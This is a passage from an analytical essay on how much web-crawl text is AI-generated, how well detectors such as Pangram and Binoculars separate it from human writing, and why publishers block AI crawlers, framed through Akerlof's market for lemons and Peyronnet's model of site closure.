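It is uncertain why the growth in generated articles levelled off. Graphite suspects that publishers found these articles did badly in search. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) cites an earlier Graphite analysis in which humans wrote 86% of the articles appearing in search. If search engines favour human articles, they help protect the market for readers from lemons. But they may instead favour established sites, which publish less generated text. The plateau could also appear because detectors miss some generated articles. Graphite found that they missed fewer than 2% on average, but it tested them on articles straight from a model, not on drafts that a person had reworked.

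The August 2026 crawl contained roughly 0.95 billion human-written pages, if 58% of its 2.14 billion pages had enough text, as in the archive as a whole, and 76% of those were free of generated text. The average crawl since 2019 had 1.59 billion pages with enough text, and before 2023 nearly all such pages were human-written. More than half of the drop from that level comes from smaller crawls, so the drop is not evidence that writers have left the web. A crawler that fetches a limited number of pages will also collect fewer human-written ones as generated pages multiply, even if no human-written pages are taken down.

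### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

Pew found that 10% of English pages were AI-generated, while Visokay and colleagues found 33%. The age of the pages cannot explain the difference, because the two studies used Common Crawl data collected a month apart. Both also relied mainly on the same detector, an open model from the company Pangram.

Part of the gap comes from which text each study tested. Visokay and colleagues dropped short pages and extracted the main text from the rest. They calculate that if they had kept all English pages and skipped the extraction, which is closer to what Pew did, the detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19%. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure.

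The studies also set the detector differently. With Pew's settings, it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by people. With Visokay and colleagues' settings, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Pew's stricter settings produce fewer false alarms but miss more generated text, so its count is probably too low.

Finally, Pew reports the raw share of flagged pages, while Visokay and colleagues correct for errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

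true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a detector flags 4.5% of human pages and 72% of generated ones. If it flags 20% of a crawl, the true share of generated pages is (20 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or 23%. If it flags only 8%, the true share is about 5%, and most of the flags are false alarms. Raw counts exaggerate the amount of generated text when there is little of it and understate it when there is a lot. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with false-alarm rates that vary by language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links.

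This makes their figure the better estimate of the stock, but its uncertainty is much wider than the interval of 1.5 points. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022 and assumed that the rate could change only once after that. If human writing has gradually come to look more like a chatbot's, false alarms will have kept rising, and the model will have counted some of them as generated text. When they let the rate drift continuously in a small trial, the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the data which version was right. When they assumed that the error rates never changed, the estimate was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse.

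The trial also implied that generated text had recently declined, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that does not depend on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 6.3 per 10,000 words in early 2025 to 11.2 in early 2026. However, people can pick up the habit too, and a set of words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", has hardly become more common since early 2024. Generated text has probably increased, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

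The studies also define generated text differently. Graphite generally counts an article as generated only if a model wrote most of it. Visokay and colleagues include pages that a person wrote and a model revised. In one test they report, Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a model had written less than a quarter of the text. Some of the 24% is therefore human writing that a chatbot edited. None of the four studies measured how much of the generated text is filler, so even a perfect count of generated pages would not show how many are lemons.

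### Which sites have the most

Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for domains with many links from other well-linked domains. In August 2026, AI-generated text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the sites of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The share rose in each lower tier, reaching 27.5% in the lowest. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain very little of this rise.

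The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth in generated text since December 2021, but they also hold 71% of the pages, so the growth is less lopsided than the first figure suggests. Sites in these tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Such sites are not necessarily filler, because a roofer who asks a chatbot to write up a list of services and prices may be publishing facts that appear nowhere else.

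The type of domain makes a bigger difference. Generated text appears on an estimated 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov, which American universities and government bodies use. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order but lower shares, with 9% for .com, 5% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov. Their .gov figure for 2026 comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, so it is barely distinguishable from the detector's false alarms.

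Professional journalism also seems to have less AI-generated text than the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

Page length matters because developers measure training data in tokens, not pages. Visokay and colleagues found generated text on 30% of pages with 300 words or more, but on only 15% of those with fewer than 150. The gap may be partly an artefact, because detectors work less well on short texts and the researchers assumed that the detection rate is the same at every length. If the gap is real, pages with generated text contain more than 24% of the words in a crawl, although people may have written many of those words.

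### What generated pages are like

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common complaints about AI text, such as that it is making the web more uniform or less accurate. For each complaint, they calculated a measure for the pages in every monthly sample and checked whether it changed with the share of generated text.

Two of the six claims held up. In months with more generated text, pages were more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. In a direct comparison, generated pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were. But on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was only 0.07 for generated pages and 0.05 for human ones, so two random pages had little in common either way. The average score for positive tone was 0.70 for generated pages and 0.34 for the rest. Both gaps may partly reflect what people use AI to write, such as marketing copy,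 which is cheerful and repetitive even when humans write it.

They found no significant change in writing style, in the number of links to other sites or in how repetitive the text was. They also found no significant increase in false statements, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed thought they were seeing more.

The result on false statements is weak evidence that generated text is accurate. Fifty fact-checkers each examined claims from five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles from a 33-month period, or fewer than eight per month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. The evidence for a loss of variety is stronger. That loss may also matter more to a curator, because a page that repeats what thousands of others contain adds little to a corpus even if every sentence is true.

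### Small languages

Languages other than English seem to have less generated text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 17.0% of pages with no English, compared with 32.8% of English-only pages, and that the gap is growing. Their 17.0% estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% under different assumptions. It is also an average across all non-English languages, including large ones such as Chinese and French, so it is a poor guide to the small ones. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which they had no test data.

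Their method also misses an older source of machine-written text. Because they treat all pages from before 2022 as essentially human, they count the large amount of machine translation already on the web as human writing. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, all with at least one translation elsewhere on the web, from crawls between 2017 and 2020. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages were worse translations than those in only two, scoring 68.3 against 74.5 on an automatic measure of quality, which suggests that machines had produced the more widely translated sentences.

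Such sentences were most common in small languages. In the ten languages with the most text, a sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in smaller languages. They had to infer this because they had no count of the total text in the 36 smallest languages. Their often-quoted figure of 57.1% is the share of these translated sentences that appeared in three or more languages, not a share of all web text.

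Much of this text was filler before it was translated. When Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the most widely translated English sentences on conversation and opinion, most came from articles that needed little or no expertise, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. Publishers had probably written the articles in English to earn advertising revenue, then machine-translated them to earn more. Web text in small languages therefore contained a lot of filler years before ChatGPT.

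Wikipedia, sometimes the largest source of text in a small language, has the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of the Wikimedia committee that oversees language editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translators had often produced nonsense.

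A curator who cannot read Greenlandic is as uninformed as any buyer in Akerlof's model, and quality filters trained on English are unlikely to help much. But the people who post the text often cannot judge it either. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) reports that some are well-meaning volunteers who want to narrow the gap between languages but lack the expertise to tell whether their work is accurate. Akerlof's result requires sellers who know more than buyers, whereas the dilution here is mostly accidental. Machine text did not drive the Greenlandic writers away either, since only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades.

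## Whether a curator can tell generated text from human text

Researchers can estimate how much of a crawl is AI-generated even with a mediocre detector, because they can correct the total for the detector's errors. A curator has a harder task because they must decide which pages to keep, and a corrected total doesn't show which pages the detector mislabeled. If detectors didn't help with that decision, curators would know as little about a page's origin as Akerlof's buyers know about a used car's defects.

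How well a curator can tell generated text from human text depends largely on the curator's budget. The best detectors make very few mistakes on ordinary English prose, but running them on billions of pages is expensive. One popular cheap detector now misses nearly all the text that some of the newest models generate.

### How detectors work

Most detectors are either trained classifiers or perplexity methods. A trained classifier is a language model that has learned from labelled examples of human and generated text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram, trained its first detector. They paired human texts with "synthetic mirrors", generated texts of similar length on the same subject, so that the classifier could not simply learn to recognize topics. They then ran it over a large collection of human writing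 and retrained it on the texts it had wrongly flagged as generated, along with their mirrors. This step, called hard negative mining, greatly reduces false alarms. Open Pangram, the free detector that both Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues relied on, is a small classifier from the same company.

Perplexity methods need no labelled examples. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and generated text is usually less surprising than human text because models favour likely words. But an odd subject makes any text surprising, whoever wrote it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) deals with this by using two language models and dividing the surprise of the actual text by the surprise to expect at the same places:

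score = Σ log q(x) / Σ Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here x is the actual token at each position, and p and q are the two models' probabilities for every possible token v there. The outer sums run over all positions in the text. The denominator is the average surprise under the second model if the first model had chosen each token. Suppose that figure is 2.5 per token. A text with an actual surprise of 2.1 scores 0.84, and one with 2.4 scores 0.96. With a typical threshold of about 0.90, Binoculars would flag only the first text.

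### Error rates on web pages

Visokay and colleagues ran both detectors on more than a million English pages that Common Crawl collected before 2022, so almost every page the detectors flagged as AI-generated must be a false alarm.

| Pages from before 2022 | Share Open Pangram wrongly flags | Share Binoculars wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
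| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Both detectors were set to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection, so web pages cause more false alarms than test texts. The false alarms cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detectors more than the writing does. Binoculars does badly on short texts because it has few words to average over.

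The researchers tested the detectors on collections with known authorship. Open Pangram caught 72.0% of the generated English texts, which came mostly from 2023 models, and Binoculars caught 72.7%. Generated text was much harder for both to detect in eight other languages, where Open Pangram caught 36% and Binoculars 15%, while Pangram 4, a commercial detector, caught 71%.

Even these figures may overstate how well Binoculars works. When Visokay and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the web pages themselves, the implied catch rate was close to the false-alarm rate, so a flag from Binoculars gave almost no information about whether a page was generated. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports a likely reason. Binoculars could detect the sites made for the study in 2025 with Wix's AI website builder. Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, and the study's Binoculars-based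 method missed all 67 sites made with the new version. The median page's score rose from 0.86 to 0.97. The method also missed sites made for the study with recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Scores on test collections can also overstate how well trained classifiers work. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined a popular collection in which 98.5% of the texts from one model contained simple giveaways, usually an opening such as "Here is". A classifier trained on these texts learned to rely on the giveaways, which a publisher can easily delete. Overlap between training and test data can inflate scores as well. When Visokay and colleagues excluded the test texts most similar to Open Pangram's training data, its measured catch rate for English fell from 90% to 73%.

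Bestvater and colleagues ran Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 web pages and found that they agreed on 96%. Most of the pages were human-written, so two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates, would still have agreed on about 90%. The two models flagged similar numbers of pages but often disagreed about which ones.

### The best detectors and their cost

Pangram reports very low error rates for its commercial detectors. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company found that Pangram 4 caught 99.66% of generated texts and wrongly flagged one human text in 24,000. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) gives false-alarm rates for an earlier version of 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry. Lists, manuals and templated writing are common on the web, and the paper warns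 that they cause more false alarms than other text.

Outside tests broadly support the company's claims. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two as generated. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages and 297 that models had written from a basic prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 4%, and all three caught at least 99% of the generated ones. Detection rates are lower for rewritten text and for text imitating a particular author, of which the detectors missed between 10% and 18%.

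A curator can now also ask a general-purpose model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models a short prompt and one document at a time, with no web access. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully generated texts. Of 9,687 texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. In 2024 this method hardly worked. GPT-4o was 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. One co-author works for Pangram, but the finding that general models match its detector hardly favours the company. A bigger limitation for curators is that the human texts were all in English and included no messy web text, such as machine-translated spam.

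Running these methods on a whole crawl is expensive. Desai and colleagues put the cost of testing 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words each, at 376 dollars for Pangram 4.1 and 27 dollars for GPT-6.1 Sol. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl has roughly 1.24 billion pages with enough text to test. At those rates, checking them all would cost about 470 million dollars with Pangram or 33 million with Sol. Binoculars would cost about 250,000 dollars, judging by what He and Govindan paid.

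A curator can save most of this money by running the ordinary filters first. If one page in 29 survives, as in the Meituan corpus, about 74 million of the crawl's 2.14 billion pages remain, and Sol could check them for about 2 million dollars. A large developer could afford that, but a university group probably could not. For English prose, then, cost is more of an obstacle to identifying a page's origin than hidden information is. This makes the web more like the situation Gresham's law describes, in which people can tell good coins from bad, than like a market for lemons.

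### A limit on every detector

Detectors might stop working as models come to write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to even the best possible detector. It uses two quantities:

- AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that a detector gives a random generated text a higher "machine" score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.
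- The total variation distance, TV, measures how different the two kinds of text are. For any set of possible texts, compare the probability that a model's text falls in the set with the probability that a person's does. TV is the largest such difference. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its catch rate can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Averaging this maximum catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit:

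AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, which is little better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts could catch at most 11% of generated ones. If TV is 0.5, the limit on AUROC rises to 0.875.

A detector's accuracy also sets a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text. If a detector catches 97% of generated texts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97 for those texts. Sadasivan and colleagues found in experiments that TV shrank as models became more advanced, and it may shrink further. But three years later, text generated from a plain prompt is still far from the point where detection becomes impossible. Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in He and Govindan's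 test of new Wix posts and old human pages, so this limit does not explain why Binoculars failed on the new Wix sites either.

The limit also assumes that the detector sees only one text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) proves that, with enough texts from the same source, a good detector can tell human text from generated text whenever the two differ at all. This is because the total variation distance between collections of human and generated texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows.

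Suppose the only difference between generated and human text is a turn of phrase that appears on 55% of generated pages and 45% of human ones, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. A curator who looks at one page and guesses from the phrase is right 55% of the time. If every page on a site has the same kind of author, the phrase appears independently on each page, and the curator goes with the majority of the single-page guesses, they are right about 65% of the time with 15 pages, 84% with 101 pages and 99.9% with 1,001 pages.

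### Judging whole sites

A curator can get many texts from one website, and filler sites tend to be large. The researchers He and Govindan took 15 pages from each site, each with enough English prose and little text repeated from other pages, and scored them with Binoculars. A simple classifier then labeled the site based on the spread of its 15 scores. They tested the classifier on sites from 2014 and on copies of such sites with the main text replaced by generated text.

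In nine trials out of ten, with one page per site, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.70% of the human sites and missed at most 15.2% of the generated ones. With 15 pages, these limits fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. Part of this accuracy came from how the researchers chose the pages. When they allowed any English page, the classifier made about ten times as many errors of each kind.

However, checking more pages removes only errors that vary from page to page. Text from the newest models gets human-like scores on almost every page, so checking 15 pages is no better than checking one. Similarly, a template that triggers false alarms will do so across a whole site.

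Judging whole sites also leaves out much of the web. Of about 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan drew from Common Crawl, only 117,069 had 15 suitable pages. A forum or blogging platform may have millions of pages, but many people wrote them, so they don't count as samples from one source.

Sometimes several sites share a source. He and Govindan looked for sites that used the same account on AdSense, Google's advertising service, which means the same owner collects the revenue. One group contained 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home decoration, with more than 290,000 posts in all. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. In another group, 32 sites ran on identical code and linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. A curator can find many of these traces in the raw HTML of a crawl, but extracting the text removes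 them.

Shared ownership is only a clue that a site's text is generated, because some owners run both human-written and generated sites. Among sites with an AdSense account, 17.3% of those dominated by generated text shared the account with another site, compared with 8.8% of the others. A search for shared accounts would therefore miss most sites dominated by generated text.

Google researchers have tried a similar approach on video platforms. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, their system groups accounts that probably belong to the same operator, then checks whether they publish the same templated stories. If enough of them do, it removes the whole group. This helps against spammers who generate many variations of one item, because the system can link them to the same operator even when each variation looks new. The article gives no error rates. Google can also use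 private information about its account holders, which a curator who downloads a crawl doesn't have.

Readers do not yet seem to benefit much from such methods. In 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, He and Govindan found that sites dominated by generated text ranked almost as high as other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11 for the others. If Bing could recognize the sites dominated by generated text, it did not use that information to lower their ranking.

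### What an imperfect filter achieves

A detector doesn't have to be perfect to change what ends up in a corpus. Let g be the generated share of a crawl, d the share of generated pages that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. If the curator drops every flagged page, the generated share of what remains is

g(1 − d) / [g(1 − d) + (1 − g)(1 − f)].

If 24% of the text is generated, a detector that catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of the human text reduces the generated share to about 3% (0.024 / (0.024 + 0.752)). A detector that catches only half of the generated text still reduces the share to about 14%.

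| Detector | Generated pages caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | Generated share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Catches half | 50% | 1% | 14% |
| Open Pangram and Binoculars both flag the page | 58% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Open Pangram alone | 72% | 4.5% | 8% |
| Catches nine in ten | 90% | 1% | 3% |
| Pangram 4.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | about 0.01% | 1% |

The rows for named detectors use their results on English text, so they are accurate only if the catch rates carry over to the web, which is doubtful for Binoculars. The row for two detectors uses Visokay and colleagues' finding that the pair's false alarms are almost unrelated. Requiring both detectors to flag a text reduces false alarms to 0.3% but misses more generated text.

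Partial detection also weakens the lemons problem. In the earlier example of a curator who pays for pages, human pages cost 8 to supply and are worth 10, and filler costs 1 and is worth 2. Without a detector, human writers leave once filler exceeds 25% of the pages on offer. Suppose the curator pays only for pages that pass a detector, which wrongly rejects 1% of human pages. Human writers then need a price of about 8.08 to make up for the rejected pages. If the detector catches half the filler, they stay until filler reaches about 38% of the pages on offer, and if it catches 90%, they stay until filler reaches about 76%.

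Filler also becomes unprofitable if the detector catches 90% of it. Only one filler page in ten gets through, and the curator always pays less than 10 for it, so an average filler page earns less than the 1 it costs. If the detector catches 50%, an average filler page still earns about 4 or more, so sellers would keep offering filler. When a curator copies pages for free, however, a detector only removes filler from the corpus and doesn't change anyone's income.

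### Edited and mixed text

This arithmetic treats every page as either human or generated, but many pages are both. Desai and colleagues separate a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. A person or a model can supply either one. A roofer who has a chatbot write up a price list supplies only the ideas. A model usually supplies both the prose and the ideas in filler.

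Text like the roofer's is the hardest for detectors to classify. On a sample of 860 documents, the best models classified the prose correctly in 96% to 99% of fully generated texts, but in only about 80% of texts with human ideas. Part of the difficulty is that the tests count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including some in which the model typically changed just 2% of the words. Pangram, by contrast, labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

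Detectors also disagree about text that people wrote with a model's help. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 94% of such essays and scientific texts, while Binoculars flagged only 34%. The choice of detector therefore determines whether a curator keeps or discards most of this writing.

A score for the amount of editing may be more useful than a yes or no. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates how heavily a model edited each word, then multiplies the share of the text that the model changed by the intensity of those changes. A page scores 0.18 if a model rewrote a fifth of it with an intensity of 0.9, or if it polished 90% of it with an intensity of 0.2. The first page may contain a generated paragraph of doubtful value, while the second may be a careful human article with smoother sentences, so a curator would want to see both the share and the intensity.

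Editing is also harder to recognize by style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds no uniform style in edited text, although some words indicate editing, such as "notably", which appears 27 times as often as in human text. A stricter policy towards mixed text also produces more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Very few were labeled "AI", but the false-alarm rate of GPTZero, one of the detectors, rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

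Curators care more about the ideas than the prose, and models can now also judge where the ideas came from. In the sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 identified their source correctly 97% of the time. Other leading models did worse when a person had retold a model's story in their own words. Gemini 4 Argon recognized the ideas as a model's in only 30% of these cases. Knowing who had the ideas doesn't show whether they are true or useful.

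### The human writers whom detectors exclude

A false alarm can seriously harm an author. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. One mistaken exclusion hardly matters to a curator, but the August crawl has about 0.95 billion human pages with enough text, so a 1% false-alarm rate would exclude 9.5 million of them, and a 4.5% rate would exclude 43 million.

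False alarms also affect some kinds of writing more than others. Open Pangram flags more than a quarter of older pages that combine English with another language, so a curator who relied on it would lose much of the writing on bilingual sites. Masrour and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.17% for academic writing that had gone through Google Translate, about eight times the rate for English originals. That is still low, but the errors affect people who write in their own language and translate.

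A detector's result can also depend on how much of a text it is given. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports that Pangram classified one section of his essay as entirely AI-written but the whole essay, about 5,000 words long, as entirely human-written, with high confidence both times. A curator who splits long pages into passages before checking them could therefore discard parts of an essay that would have passed as a whole.

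## Whether human writers close their sites or stop publishing

A detector can only sort pages that reach the crawl, and human writers can keep new work out of the crawl by closing their sites to crawlers or by writing less. People can still read a site that is closed to crawlers, and a curator may still be able to buy its text, but text that is never written is unavailable to everyone. Either response fits Akerlof's model only if the better writers leave first, and leave because nobody can recognize their quality.

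### Peyronnet's model of closing

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) gives the fullest theory of site closure. It describes a search engine that answers questions directly from the pages it has crawled. The extraction rate, e, is the fraction of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visitor back. At e = 0 the engine only supplies links, and at e = 1 nobody clicks through to the source.

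Publishers differ in quality, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. An open publisher earns r(1 − e)θ, where r is the income per unit of quality that search visitors would bring if the engine kept nothing. A closed publisher blocks the engine's crawler and earns ωθ − κ. Here ω is the income per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and loyal readers, and κ is a fixed cost of closing. Peyronnet assumes that κ is smaller than ω and ω smaller than r. A publisher stays open as long as

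r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ.

With r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.2, the best publisher (θ = 1) earns 1 − e if open and 0.4 if closed, so it closes once e exceeds 0.6. At e = 0.8, an open publisher earns 0.2θ and a closed one earns 0.6θ − 0.2. These are equal at θ = 0.5, so every publisher above that quality closes. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean quality of open sites falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

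| Extraction rate e | Best publisher still open (θ) | Mean quality of open publishers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When e exceeds 0.4, the alternatives pay writers more per unit of quality than search does. Between 0.4 and 0.6, nobody closes their site because the extra income doesn't cover the fixed cost of closing. Above 0.6, the best writers close first because the gain from closing increases with quality, while the cost is the same for everyone.

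In Peyronnet's model, quality is observable, and good publishers leave because they have better alternatives. Peyronnet calls this "adverse selection, but not through Akerlof's classical information mechanism." A better detector or quality filter would therefore not bring those publishers back.

Hidden quality would even keep some good publishers in the crawl for longer. If readers could not recognize good work, fewer would subscribe to it, so publishers would have less reason to close their sites. With ω at 0.4 instead of 0.6, closing begins only at e = 0.8. But the publishers would have less money to spend on writing.

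### The erosion threshold

Peyronnet also asks whether the open web can replace its text as fast as it goes out of date. Let N be the amount of usable text open to crawlers, and K the most that the web can sustain given limits such as readers' attention. N changes at the rate

n(e) × N(1 − N/K) − λ(e) × N.

Open publishers pay for new text out of their income. As e rises, each page earns less and the best publishers close their sites, so n falls. Peyronnet assumes that publishers will also switch from durable pages, which an engine can exploit most easily, to perishable material such as live data. The rate at which text goes out of date, λ, therefore rises with e.

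The erosion threshold is the value of e at which n equals λ. Below it, the open web shrinks to a stable size, but above it, text goes out of date faster than publishers replace it and N falls towards zero. In Peyronnet's numerical example, where κ is 0.3, publishers begin closing their sites at e = 0.70 and the threshold is about 0.74. With κ at 0.2 and the other values unchanged, they begin at 0.60 and the threshold is about 0.66. On those numbers, an open web with e at 0.8 would keep shrinking, eventually by about 10% per period, rather than settle at half its former quality.

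A search company that cares only about today's answers has no reason to keep e below the point where sites start closing, because up to that point raising e improves its answers without visible harm. A company that plans ahead stays below the erosion threshold. Competition pushes even far-sighted companies towards that threshold, because a company that keeps e low bears the whole disadvantage itself but shares the benefit with its rivals. In Peyronnet's example, a single engine would choose an e of 0.54, each of two engines 0.62, and each of fifty 0.72. Users like getting direct answers every time they search, but in the long run they are best served by an e no higher than the one a single far-sighted engine would choose.

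The prediction of extinction depends heavily on assuming that search income pays for all new text. Volunteers, universities and statistics offices publish without it. If they added text equal to 2% of K in each period, the open web at e = 0.8 would settle at about 19% of K instead of vanishing. That is still a severe loss, but a curator would have some text left to select from.

The link between search and training data is also weak. Sites lose visitors because a search engine answers their questions, not because Common Crawl has copied the page. A robots.txt file can admit one crawler and bar another, so a publisher could stay out of training data and remain in search results, or the reverse. The model applies to training corpora only if publishers who feel exploited block AI crawlers in general, as many news publishers seem to do.

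### Which sites close

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff assess news outlets by hand. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their files, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

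In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler. The share reached 50% by January 2024, then rose slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025. Over the whole period, the share of misinformation sites barring an AI crawler rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, is the crawler that matters most to an independent curator. By May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites barred it, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites. If those rates applied to 90 reputable news sites and ten misinformation sites, and CCBot respected every ban, about 47 reputable sites and nearly all the misinformation sites would remain. The misinformation share would rise from 10% to about 17%.

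Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites have more staff to manage access. Peyronnet cites a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti which found that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restricted AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. But popularity does not seem to explain the whole gap between reputable and misinformation sites. Of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could reach, ten set no limits on AI crawlers.

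The gap is much less clear for active blocking, where a server refuses a crawler's requests whatever the robots.txt file allows. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. For a second Anthropic crawler, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, possibly because some use security services that block unfamiliar bots.

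Hidden quality probably doesn't explain the gap in robots.txt files, because Media Bias/Fact Check could tell the two groups of sites apart, and a curator using its list presumably could too. News publishers have reporting to sell, while a site that spreads a message gains when others copy it. That difference fits Peyronnet's account of unequal alternatives better than Akerlof's account of uninformed buyers.

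Closing a site to AI crawlers has since become easier. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a network company that carries more than 16% of internet traffic, moved in July 2025 to block AI crawlers unless a site's owner permits them. The paper also cites Cloudflare's figure that Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. Cloudflare sells tools for charging crawlers, so it has an interest in publicizing such ratios.

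Default blocking corresponds to a lower κ in Peyronnet's model. With κ at 0.05 instead of 0.2, publishers start closing their sites at e = 0.45. At e = 0.6, every publisher stays open if κ is 0.2, but only those with θ up to 0.25 do if κ is 0.05. The default could also make the pool worse in a way the model leaves out. A busy local historian may never look at the setting, while someone who runs filler sites and wants chatbots to mention them has good reason to turn blocking off.

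### What closing costs the publisher

Publishers that block AI crawlers seem to lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that about 75% of the top news publishers began blocking at various times from mid-2023. Compared with publishers that had not yet blocked or never did, those that blocked lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks. A separate panel of American households' browsing showed a similar but less certain fall, which suggests that the missing visits were not just bots.

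Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of going to its site. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because publishers chose when to block and may have done so when they expected trouble. Six weeks is also a short time for people to forget a brand.

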